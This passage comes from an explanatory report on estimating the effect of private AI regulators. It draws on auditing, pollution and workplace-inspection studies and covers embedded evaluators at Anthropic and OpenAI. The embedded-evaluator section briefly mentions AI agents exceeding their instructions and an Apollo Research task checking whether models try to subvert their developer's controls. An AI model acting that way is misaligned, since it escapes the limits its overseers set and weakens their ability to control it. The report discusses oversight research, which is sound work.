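Municipalities knew when their auditor's term would end, so they could prepare. Those still waiting seemed to improve slightly in advance, which would make the estimates too low. Vannutelli found no sign that municipalities overspent one last time before the stricter auditor came, which would have been more worrying.

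It is less clear which part of the reform caused the improvement. In small municipalities, most of the effect came from places that were assigned an accountant who was new to municipal auditing. But larger municipalities, which had to have experienced auditors, also improved, so inexperienced auditors can't be the whole explanation. The effects were concentrated where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. They were also stronger where the last auditor chosen by the mayor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment. That suggests the old auditors had been lenient partly to keep their jobs. AI regulators would face the same temptation if their clients could switch regulators.

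Every municipality had an auditor both before and after the reform, so the study measures the effect of replacing auditors chosen by the mayor with independent ones. This is like comparing regulator A with regulator B. Having an auditor at all could have a much larger effect.

### When the regulator becomes part of the trend

The reform also affected municipalities it had not yet reached. Among those still waiting for a new auditor, being closer to a municipality that already had one had an effect about 60 percent as large as the main effect. Vannutelli attributes this to deterrence, since mayors may change their conduct before their own new auditors arrive. Mayors may also have copied their neighbours' ways of finding undeclared buildings.

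This is a spillover, which occurs when overseeing one party affects another's results. AI developers could affect each other through similar channels. A regulator's client might publish a test for dangerous behaviour that other companies then use. Engineers who change jobs take good practice with them, and a heavy fine for one developer may frighten the rest. Closeness between developers would depend less on geography than it does for Italian towns, and more on shared suppliers, customers or staff.

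Difference-in-differences gives the regulator no credit for spillovers, because it treats everything that happens in the comparison group as something that would have happened anyway. In the running example, that made the estimate −2. Now suppose that half of the comparison group's fall, from 18 to 12, came from copying A's clients:

| | Before | After, if A had never existed | Actual rate after | Total effect of A |
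|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients of A | 20 | 17 | 12 | −5 |
| Developers not yet overseen | 18 | 15 | 12 | −3 |

The industry trend without A was a fall of 3, and A reduced its clients' rate by a further 5. The comparison group received 60 percent of that benefit without having a regulator. In general, if T is A's total effect on its clients and s is the share of it that reaches the comparison group, then

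estimate = T × (1 − s).

An estimate of −2 means a total effect of −5 if s is 0.6, but −2.5 if s is 0.2. We cannot tell which value of s is right from the four incident rates, because they are the same in every case. The Italian figure is not a safe guide to s for AI either, because it describes the influence of nearby municipalities under a different kind of oversight.

The −2 is still right for a single client, which could have copied the others and reached 14 without its own contract. The −5 is A's contribution compared with a market in which A never existed.

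The gap is even wider for a government deciding whether A's oversight is worth its cost. Suppose each of the eight developers logs a million agent-hours a year. The difference-in-differences estimate is that A prevents 8 incidents, 2 at each of its four clients. The true total is 32, with 20 at the clients and 12 at the other developers.

Spillovers can also make a regulator look more effective than it is. If A's clients become harder to attack, criminals may turn to developers without a regulator, and customers with dangerous tasks might do the same if A's clients refuse them. When this raises the rate of harm at those developers, the comparison overstates A's effect, because some of the harm has only moved. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of spillover is larger cannot tell whether an estimate is too high or too low.

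### How researchers measure spillovers

Researchers can look for spillovers directly among firms the regulator has not visited. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Matthew Johnson (2020) studied OSHA's policy of issuing press releases about employers with large fines, which from 2009 generally meant fines above a cutoff of around $40,000. Employers fined just above the cutoff were probably much like those fined just below it, but usually only the first group got a press release. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces near each group.

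After OSHA issued a press release about an employer's fine, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and injuries fell too. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Using those neighbouring workplaces as the comparison group for the fined employer would have subtracted most of the fine's benefit.

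The deterrence Johnson measured depended on publicity that named the company. California's plan to publish only anonymised reports of AI incidents would give other developers some of the technical lessons but little reason to fear for their reputations.

A second approach varies the share of firms under oversight from one group to another. Researchers have used this design to study job-search help, where helping one person can hurt another's chances. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 235 local areas in France to have none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of their eligible young jobseekers offered help, then randomly chose which individuals would get the offer. People who were not offered help did worse in areas where many others were, so part of the programme's apparent benefit had come at their expense. Comparing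 people who were and weren't offered help within each area would not have revealed this.

For AI regulators, the results might look like these invented ones:

| Share of the group's developers under oversight | Incident rate among clients | Incident rate among the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15 |
| Half | 10 | 12 |
| All | 9 | – |

In groups where half the developers are clients, clients are at 10 and the others are at 12, a difference of only −2. Based on the groups with no oversight, the others would have been at 15, so the spillover is −3 and the total effect on clients is −5. In groups where every developer is a client, the total effect is −6, probably because clients also learn from each other.

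The design needs many groups that have little influence on each other. French towns come close enough, but AI developers compete worldwide and often build on the same few models. A government could define groups by product, such as medical note-takers or payment agents, and oversee a different share of each. However, large developers would have products in several groups and would apply lessons from one to another, so the groups with no oversight would no longer show what happens without a regulator.

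### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside assessors into their offices in late 2026, about a month apart, which looks like a small case of staggered adoption. The assessors might change how many incidents a company has, even though they are not private regulators. They have no government licence and cannot impose requirements.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from the non-profit evaluator METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the six METR staff have company laptops, desks and access to roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them but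 can require redactions in narrow categories.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Treating OpenAI as the waiting developer between the two dates, and comparing the change in its incidents with the change in Anthropic's, would meet almost none of the conditions for a fair comparison. It would also rely on one month of data from two companies.

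Both companies chose their own start dates, and did so after a run of bad news. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access in September, after details of the attack on Hugging Face had shaken the field. Сизов notes that new cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions had emerged every week or two since late August. If incidents become less frequent in 2027, some of the decline may be regression to the mean, and some will be due to whatever else the companies did in response to the attack.

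OpenAI's start date was partly a spillover from Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's promise of 12 September as a response to a similar one from Anthropic. Having made that promise, OpenAI knew throughout the month of the supposed comparison that assessors were coming, and it had time to prepare. METR now works inside both companies, so what it learns at one can easily shape what it looks for at the other.

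The period before the assessors arrived was not free of outside scrutiny, either. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models. Google and Meta, which would be the natural comparison companies, have also promised outside scrutiny. They joined Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia in a White House accord whose commitments include independent audits, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so these companies can also choose when to start.

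The two programmes differ so much that one number could not describe the effect of both. At OpenAI alone, the assessors have quite different jobs:

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, checking whether models try to subvert their developer's controls |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training by trial and error |
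| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether they may see more than the agreed material. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes "scoped rules of access", and the scope may have been narrower than planned. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo's head of research said in early December that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

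A company that sets the scope of an assessment can steer assessors away from its worst problems or directly to them, and either choice would affect the results. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced another evaluator in September, acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. OpenAI made a similar point to NPR.

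Other changes coincided with the assessors' arrival. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run until at least January 2027 and introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers could use newly trained frontier models. Both steps could reduce incidents. The assessors may have influenced these steps, but the dates alone don't show whether they did. With only one company on each side of the comparison, the effects of such events don't average out.

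METR is tasked with looking for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, among other things, so the number of known incidents may well rise at first. Outsiders will have trouble correcting for this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Transluce may not publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models.

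The other companies in the accord could still provide a better comparison if they gave up some of these choices. An outside body could set the order in which they take on assessors and give every assessor the same scope. The companies would also have to keep their earlier logs for reviewers to search. Without such an agreement, each company that starts a new programme will choose its own start date and assessors.

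## Assigning clients to regulators at random

A government can take the choice of regulator away from both developers and regulators by drawing lots. A lottery can settle three different matters, and each answers a different question:

| What the lottery decides | Comparison | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a developer has a regulator | Developers with a regulator and developers still without one | Whether oversight reduces incidents |
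| Which regulator a developer has | Clients of A and clients of the other regulators | Whether A does better than its rivals |
| Which rules govern how regulators get clients and pay | Developers under new rules and developers under old ones | Whether the new rules make oversight work better |

Economists have studied lotteries of the first kind among workplace inspectors and run an experiment of the third kind on pollution auditors. In neither case did they rank individual inspectors or auditors by their results, and a licensing authority would need such a ranking to choose between regulators A and B.

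### Why chance removes selection

Suppose regulators A and B are equally good and four developers choose between them. Two careful developers would have 10 incidents per million agent-hours under either regulator, and two careless ones would have 30. If the careful developers choose A and the careless ones choose B, A's clients average 10 and B's average 30. A then seems to prevent 20 more incidents per million agent-hours than B, although the whole difference comes from the developers.

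A scheme's own rules can also make it look more effective than it is. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, gave Congress the example of OSHA's voluntary safety programme. Its members had injury rates far below their industries' averages, but they needed a below-average rate to join and to stay in.

If a lottery gives each regulator two of the four developers, there are six equally likely draws. In one, A gets both careful developers and looks better than B by 20, and in another it gets both careless ones and looks worse by 20. In the other four, each regulator gets one of each kind and the difference is zero. The average difference over all six draws is zero, which is correct. Any other confounder also averages out over the draws, including those nobody has measured, because the draw does not depend on a company's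 managers, products or safety budget.

The estimator is a subtraction:

effect of A relative to the others = average rate among developers drawn for A − average rate among developers drawn for other regulators.

The estimate is right on average, but the authority can hold the draw only once, and in the example one draw in three gives an error of 20. The authority can prevent this by first pairing similar developers and then tossing a coin within each pair. If it pairs the two careful developers and the two careless ones, A gets one of each in every draw, and the estimate is always zero. With pairing, the estimator is the average difference within pairs. With more than two regulators, the authority can use larger groups of similar developers, which statisticians call blocks.

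The analyst must keep developers in the groups the lottery put them in. If a developer assigned to A switches to B, its results still count towards A's average. Dropping it or moving it to B's group would reintroduce selection bias, since developers that leave a demanding regulator probably differ from those that stay.

A lottery does nothing about incomplete incident counts, so somebody independent still has to count the incidents in both groups.

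### The Gujarat audit trial

The best experiment on rules for private overseers comes from Gujarat, an Indian state with severe industrial pollution. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its dirtier plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons each year and reports to the state pollution board. Unlike a private AI regulator, these auditors cannot impose requirements, but they have the same reason to please the companies that pay them.

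Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Proper measurement at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution board to test a different arrangement. The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. By lottery, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 came under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

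- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without notice and usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings agreed with the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

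Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules. The auditors of those plants had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants as just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but the back-checks found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

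The improvement does not seem to come from better auditors joining the new scheme. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues also compared each firm's reports with back-checks and again found more honest reporting under the new rules, but in this smaller sample the difference was not statistically significant.

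Plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical gap between a plant's reading and the average. The data fit anything from almost no reduction to about 0.4 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the result. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because those plants had long records of violations.

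The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Almost all the reduction came from the plants that polluted most, probably because honest audits changed behaviour mainly where the government was likely to act on them. The pollution board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in less than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

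Reported pollution rose by about 0.10 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules, even though real pollution fell. A government with only the auditors' reports would have concluded that the reform had made the plants dirtier. The diligent regulator in the earlier invented example had the same problem.

The trial tested its four changes as a package, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Without back-checks, for instance, an auditor could keep a higher fee and still invent the readings. The accuracy bonus may have had its own effect, since reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Other changes at that time could also have contributed.

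The trial also does not show which auditors reduced pollution most. Their bonuses depended on their accuracy, but nobody estimated each auditor's effect on its plants. Random assignment would have made that comparison fair, but the estimates would have been very imprecise because 27 audit firms shared the 233 plants in 2010, fewer than nine each on average. Like Italy's reform of municipal auditors, the trial is evidence about the effects of rules among organisations that were all required to have an auditor anyway.

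### Doubling the inspections

The same economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat, this time with government inspectors. It covered 960 plants, 481 of which were to get extra inspections, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a project summary from J-PAL, the research network that organised the study. Each of the 481 was to have at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter. The pollution board could not choose which plants got the extra inspections.

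*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) reported the team's preliminary results. Inspections roughly doubled, from two to four a year, and inspectors cited the plants for more violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The final version, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), reached much the same conclusion, that the plants "only slightly increased compliance".

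Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the extra random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the board chose for itself. Left to itself, the board inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might make ten visits a year to those it expected to pollute most. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the board's chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model because the experiment did not compare the two kinds of inspection directly. An earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), also estimated that a random inspection cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one.

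If a regulator normally chooses which systems to examine, an experiment that makes it examine systems at random measures a weaker form of its work. It is safer to assign developers to the regulator at random and then let it work as it usually does.

### Workplace inspections in California

Ordinary workplace inspections are poor evidence of an inspector's effect because many follow an accident or a complaint. The inspected workplaces therefore start with high injury rates, some of which would have fallen without an inspection. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), a short account of plans for a federal trial, gives this as a reason why studies using matching or regression can be highly inaccurate.

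From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), the study behind Levine's testimony, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but did not get a random inspection. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The margins of error run from about 2 to 16 percent for injuries and from 8 to 40 percent for costs, converted from what appear to be logarithms in the paper. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed sales, employment or companies' survival.

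The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that companies keep for the safety agency, because inspectors often order companies to keep fuller logs. Levine told Congress that reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

The study is not quite a true randomised experiment. In its review, the U.S. Department of Labor noted that the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to construct a comparison group by matching on industry, region and size. That group may include workplaces that the agency drew but did not inspect, because inspectors had some discretion. The department rated the causal evidence as moderate. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, so inspections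 probably reduced them, but the estimate depends partly on how good the matching was. An AI licensing authority could avoid this weakness with almost no effort by keeping a list of every developer in each draw.

### The federal inspection lottery

Each year, federal OSHA listed about 3,500 workplaces with very high injury rates and another 7,000 with the next highest. When a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect into a computer program, which selected that many at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used the random selections from 2001 to 2010 to estimate what the inspections achieved in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*.

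Winning or losing the draw did not fully determine who got an inspection. According to the study's online appendix, OSHA had inspected 78 percent of the drawn workplaces by the fourth year after the draw, along with 28 percent of those it had not drawn. Serious injuries, meaning those that kept someone off work, were about 3.5 percent lower among the drawn workplaces. This is the effect of being drawn, which researchers call the intention-to-treat effect. It understates the effect of an inspection because some drawn workplaces never had one and some others did. A simple correction is

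effect of inspection = effect of being drawn ÷ difference in the share inspected = −3.5% ÷ (0.78 − 0.28) = −7%.

The published estimate is somewhat larger, at 9 percent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years.

That 9 percent is less certain than its closeness to the California figure might suggest. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the project's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports the researchers' preplanned analysis, which found a fall of 3 percent from being drawn for inspection and 4 percent from being inspected. The result narrowly missed statistical significance. The 4 percent is probably too low, because it isn't adjusted for inspections in the comparison group. Together, the studies make it likely that a random inspection prevents some serious injuries, but the effect could easily be half the headline figure.

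Dividing by the difference in inspections is valid only if the draw affected injuries through inspections alone. That seems reasonable for OSHA, since employers did not learn they were on the list until an inspector arrived. Johnson and colleagues also looked at workplaces that were not inspected. Those just above the cutoff for a list had no fewer injuries than those just below it, although they had faced a much higher risk of inspection. AI developers would know which regulator they had drawn and might start preparing at once, so the correction would be harder to defend.

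The researchers also used the lottery to learn where inspections do the most good. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose workplaces, and they recommended this approach in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). A regulator that always follows its own judgement never finds out what its visits would have achieved elsewhere, so a few years of partly random allocation can improve its targeting later.

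### Specialist regulators and the wrong clients

Random assignment can destroy the benefit of expertise. Suppose that A understands payment agents and B understands medical ones:

| | Incident rate under A | Incident rate under B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of payment agents | 10 | 18 |
| Developers of medical agents | 18 | 10 |

If developers choose the regulator that knows their product, every developer has an incident rate of 10. If they are assigned by lottery regardless of product, each regulator's clients average 14. The lottery results would show that A and B are equally good on average, but wouldn't help a hospital judge which is better for the products it uses. The lottery would also raise incidents by 40 percent while it lasted.

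The authority can avoid most of this harm by choosing at random only among regulators that have shown they are competent with the client's product. It would then compare A with other payment specialists and leave B out. This works only for products with at least two qualified regulators. If there is only one, its contribution has to be estimated some other way.

Even a qualified regulator needs time to learn a new client's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. The same is probably true of AI developers. A long assignment is fairer to the regulator, but a client may replace its main product before the assignment ends.

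### What happens to the market

A more basic objection is that a regulatory market depends on developers' freedom to choose their regulator. A regulator that receives clients by lottery has less reason to look for better methods, and a developer stuck with a slow or expensive regulator cannot leave.

In Gujarat, where clients chose their auditors and nobody checked the results, auditors competed partly by selling favourable reports. The threat of losing a licence can prevent private AI regulators from doing the same only if the government can measure their contributions. A market for regulators may therefore need some random assignment to work, even if most developers choose freely most of the time.

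A ranking of regulators made under a lottery may not hold once clients can choose their regulator again. The audit firms in Gujarat reported more honestly where plants could not dismiss them, and private AI regulators may likewise behave better under random assignment than when clients can leave. An authority might find A and B equally good under the lottery, restore free choice, and then see B become lenient to attract business.

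A lottery for oversubscribed regulators avoids much of this, because clients still choose and can still leave. Suppose seven developers apply to A, which has room for four. The authority draws four names, and the other three go to their second choice. Comparing the two groups is fair because all seven wanted A. Economists have long studied popular American schools this way, comparing children who won a place in an admissions lottery with those who applied and lost.

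The lottery's result would apply only to developers that want regulator A. It would also compare A with whatever regulators the losing developers chose next, which may differ from one developer to another. The lottery can't measure a regulator that has no queue, and some of the worst regulators may not have one. A regulator may also have a long queue because it is lenient. If that is true of A, its clients should have more incidents than the developers that lost the draw, and the lottery would help expose its leniency.

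Alternatively, a developer could keep its chosen regulator and have a randomly assigned second one for a limited period. If the second regulator only repeats a sample of the first's measurements, it provides a back-check, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If it also requires changes, the authority can compare developers that have two regulators with those that have one to see what the second adds. Neither version shows what would happen if the second regulator replaced the first.

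### Confidentiality

Developers may have good reasons to refuse a particular regulator. A regulator's staff would see unreleased models, security weaknesses and perhaps the weights, and some of them may have worked for a competitor or hope to work for one. Forcing a company to open its systems to a randomly chosen regulator also increases the number of people who could leak something dangerous.

The authority can let developers object to particular regulators before the draw but not after it. An earlier objection narrows the set of regulators a developer can draw, and the comparison remains fair if the analyst compares only developers that could have drawn the same regulators. A later objection makes the comparison unfair, because a developer could reject a regulator for being strict. The authority should still be able to remove a regulator when a real conflict comes to light, but the analyst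 would still group the developer under the regulator it first drew.

Randomising within a company further reduces the number of outsiders involved, because the developer could keep one regulator. A lottery could decide which of the developer's products get a full audit this year and which wait until next year. The products share managers and security arrangements, which removes many of the usual confounders.

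Spillovers between products may also erase much of the measured effect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, found that a random OSHA inspection at one site lowered the rate of serious injuries at the same company's other sites by 2.2 percent over the following four years. The rate fell by 7.7 percent at those in the same region.

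Two AI products built on the same model are probably more closely connected than two factories. If an audit of one product leads the developer to retrain the model, the other product benefits just as much, so comparing the two won't reveal the audit's effect. Randomising products makes more sense for problems specific to each one, such as which payments an agent may approve without asking a person.

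Johnson and colleagues detected no effect of inspections on neighbouring sites owned by other companies, which is mildly encouraging for comparisons between developers. But those inspections lacked the publicity that made OSHA's press releases powerful, and factories in the same district do not all run on software from the same few suppliers.

### Developers left waiting

If a lottery decides whether a developer has any regulator, some developers will go without one, and people may suffer harm that oversight would have prevented. Making a developer wait just to improve the evidence is hard to justify when regulators have room for everyone.

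When a new law takes effect, though, there will probably be too few qualified regulators, so some developers will have to wait whatever the government does. OSHA's local offices drew lots in a similar situation. A random order of entry would still bring every developer under oversight eventually, and it would stagger their start dates, as described earlier, without letting companies choose their own.

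The drawback is that a dangerous developer may draw a late date. The Gujarat inspections suggest that this drawback can be serious, since the inspections the board chose did far more good than random ones. A government could place the few developers it considers most dangerous under oversight first and hold the lottery among the rest. It would learn nothing from the lottery about overseeing those few, but that is a reasonable trade-off for overseeing them from the start. It could also agree in advance to end the waiting period early if the developers under oversight were doing much better than those still waiting.

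None of this arises when the lottery only decides between A and B, because every developer has a regulator throughout.

### A draw for the twelve developers

In the running example, A and B have four clients each, and the law does not yet cover the other four developers. Suppose the existing contracts expire just as the law is about to cover those four. The licensing authority could assign all twelve developers to regulators in one random draw, for a two-year term.

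It would first check that both regulators are competent with each product, and let developers declare conflicts of interest. Then it would form six pairs. Four would match one of A's old clients with a similar client of B's, and two would match new developers. A coin toss would send one member of each pair to A and the other to B.

Pairing an old client of A's with an old client of B's means that either both developers keep their regulators or both switch, so neither regulator has a familiar client while the other has an unfamiliar one. If A and B cannot each take on two new clients straight away, another coin toss could decide which of the new pairs starts first.

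A central fund would pay both regulators the same fee for comparable clients, so neither would earn more by being lenient. Independent reviewers would search the same share of every developer's logs for incidents, if possible without knowing which regulator each developer had. After two years, developers could choose freely again, with the results in front of them. These might look like this:

| Pair | Incident rate of the developer drawn for A | Incident rate of the developer drawn for B | Difference |
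|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, old clients | 15 | 18 | −3 |
| Medical notes, old clients | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| Programming, old clients | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| Customer service, old clients | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| Payments, new developers | 16 | 18 | −2 |
| Programming, new developers | 11 | 10 | +1 |

The differences add up to −6, so the estimated effect of A relative to B is −1 incident per million agent-hours. Six coin tosses can fall in 64 ways. If A and B were equally good and each developer would have had the same rate under either, 18 of the 64 would have produced a gap at least this large in one direction or the other. The authority would have a fair comparison, but it should not take away B's licence based on this result.

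## Following developers that change regulator

A licensing authority that can't assign developers to regulators by lottery can still learn from developers that change regulator by choice. A developer that moves from regulator A to regulator B usually keeps its engineers, products and customers, so comparing its incident rate before and after the move controls for its lasting characteristics. Developers that stayed with regulator A show how incident rates changed over the same period without a move.

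Suppose that one of A's four clients moves to B:

| | Incident rate before | Incident rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that moves to B | 12 | 15 | +3 |
| Developers that stay with A | 12 | 12 | 0 |

B's effect is then 3 − 0 = 3 incidents per million agent-hours higher than A's. If the rate among the developers that stayed had risen to 13, the estimate would be 2. This is difference-in-differences again, but it compares two regulators.

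To use every move at once, an analyst adds a term for each regulator to the earlier sum of effects:

rate of developer i in period t = a(i) + b(t) + r(regulator of i in period t) + e(i,t)

As before, a(i) is the developer effect, b(t) the period effect and e(i,t) the noise. The new term, r, is the effect of the developer's current regulator. We can estimate the change in b(t) from developers that keep the same regulator, and the differences in r from those that switch.

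The model comes from research on pay. *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms* (Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis, 1999) followed over a million French workers at more than 500,000 firms. A firm's average pay may be high because it pays everyone well, or because it employs people who would earn a lot anywhere. Workers who change employer make it possible to separate the two explanations, and Abowd and colleagues found that differences between workers mattered more than differences between firms.

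The model can handle a lot of selection. If careless developers always choose lenient regulators, their carelessness is part of a(i) and cancels out when they move. A move that coincides with another change at the developer is a much harder problem.

### Which regulators can be compared

The model estimates only differences between regulators. Adding 5 to every regulator's effect and subtracting 5 from every developer's would leave all the predicted rates the same, so the analyst sets one regulator's effect to zero and measures the others against it. The model therefore can't compare regulators with having no regulator, unless the law is still being phased in and the analyst can treat "no regulator" as one more regulator and count developers entering the scheme as movers.

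Developers' moves must also link the regulators being compared, directly or through other regulators. Suppose regulator B's effect on incident rates is 3 higher than A's, and developers' rates fall by 2 when they move from B to C. C's effect is then 1 higher than A's, even if nobody has moved between A and C. But if no developer joins or leaves regulator D, its clients' low incident rate could be due to D or to the clients themselves, and the model can't separate the two. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, describe the usual solution of analysing only the largest group of firms connected by workers' moves. A regulator that keeps all its clients might therefore get no rating.

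Indirect links are weaker evidence than they look. In *Do Firm Effects Add Up?*, Huang, Lamadon and colleagues (2026) examined data on 660,017 Italian workers at 42,492 firms. When their model compared two firms, on average 90.3 percent of the weight fell on chains of worker moves that passed through at least one firm outside the two firms' own industries.

That would not matter if every route between two firms gave the same answer. Suppose some developers do move directly from A to C, and their rates rise by 4, although the route through B implied a rise of only 1. The reason might be that C understands the medical agents made by developers that came from B, but not the payment agents made by those that came from A. The analyst can test for such conflicts by adding the changes around a loop, which should total zero apart from chance. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives 3 − 2 − 4 =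 −3.

Huang and colleagues tested the loops in the Italian data together and found that the totals differed from zero by more than chance would explain. They suggest using only chains that pass through comparable firms. With a handful of AI regulators, the chains would be short, but the developers that move should also be comparable. Using only payment developers to compare regulators of payment agents is safer, though it may leave just one or two moves.

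### Why few moves exaggerate the differences

If only one developer has moved to B and it then has an unlucky year, the model blames B for the bad luck. Another regulator may get credit for a lucky year. When these errors are unrelated to the regulators' true effects, they push the estimates further apart:

variance of estimated effects = variance of true effects + variance of errors

Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 3. The estimates will then have a standard deviation of √(4 + 9), or about 3.6, so the regulators will seem to differ almost twice as much as they do. Regulators with few movers are especially likely to rank at the top or bottom.

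The problem is serious even in national data on pay. Bonhomme and colleagues report that in five countries, differences between firms seemed to account for 12 to 24 percent of the variation in pay, but 5 to 17 percent after a correction for noise. They recommend dropping some of the movers at random and rerunning the analysis. If the estimated differences between firms grow as the number of movers falls, noise probably explains part of the original result too. An authority can also shrink noisy estimates towards the average.

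### Patients who move between regions

Health economists have studied patients who move between regions to separate the effects of patients and places on medical spending. In 2010, Medicare spent an average of $14,423 per patient in Miami and $7,819 in Minneapolis, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Miami's patients might be sicker or want more treatment, or its doctors might treat the same patients more intensively.

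Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, studied how patients' use of health care changed when they moved between regions. If doctors and hospitals explained all of the regional differences in use, someone who moved from Miami to Minneapolis would immediately start using as much care as people in Minneapolis. If patients explained all of the differences, moving would not change how much care they used. The study used a 20 percent sample of Medicare patients from 1998 to 2008, divided the country into 306 regions, and adjusted spending for local prices.

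In the year patients moved, their use of care changed by about half the difference between their old and new regions, and it did not drift systematically afterwards. In the full model, patients accounted for 47 percent of the gap between high-use and low-use regions, and places accounted for 53 percent. The patients' share varied from 9 to 71 percent depending on the type of care. It was larger for emergency visits and preventive care, where patients have more say, than for scans and hospital stays.

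The same calculation works for regulators:

regulators' share of the gap = (r(B) − r(A)) ÷ (average rate of B's clients − average rate of A's clients)

If B's clients average 18 incidents per million agent-hours and A's average 12, the gap is 6. The developer that moved from A to B saw its rate rise by 3, so the difference between the regulators accounts for half the gap. Comparing only the averages would overstate that difference by a factor of two.

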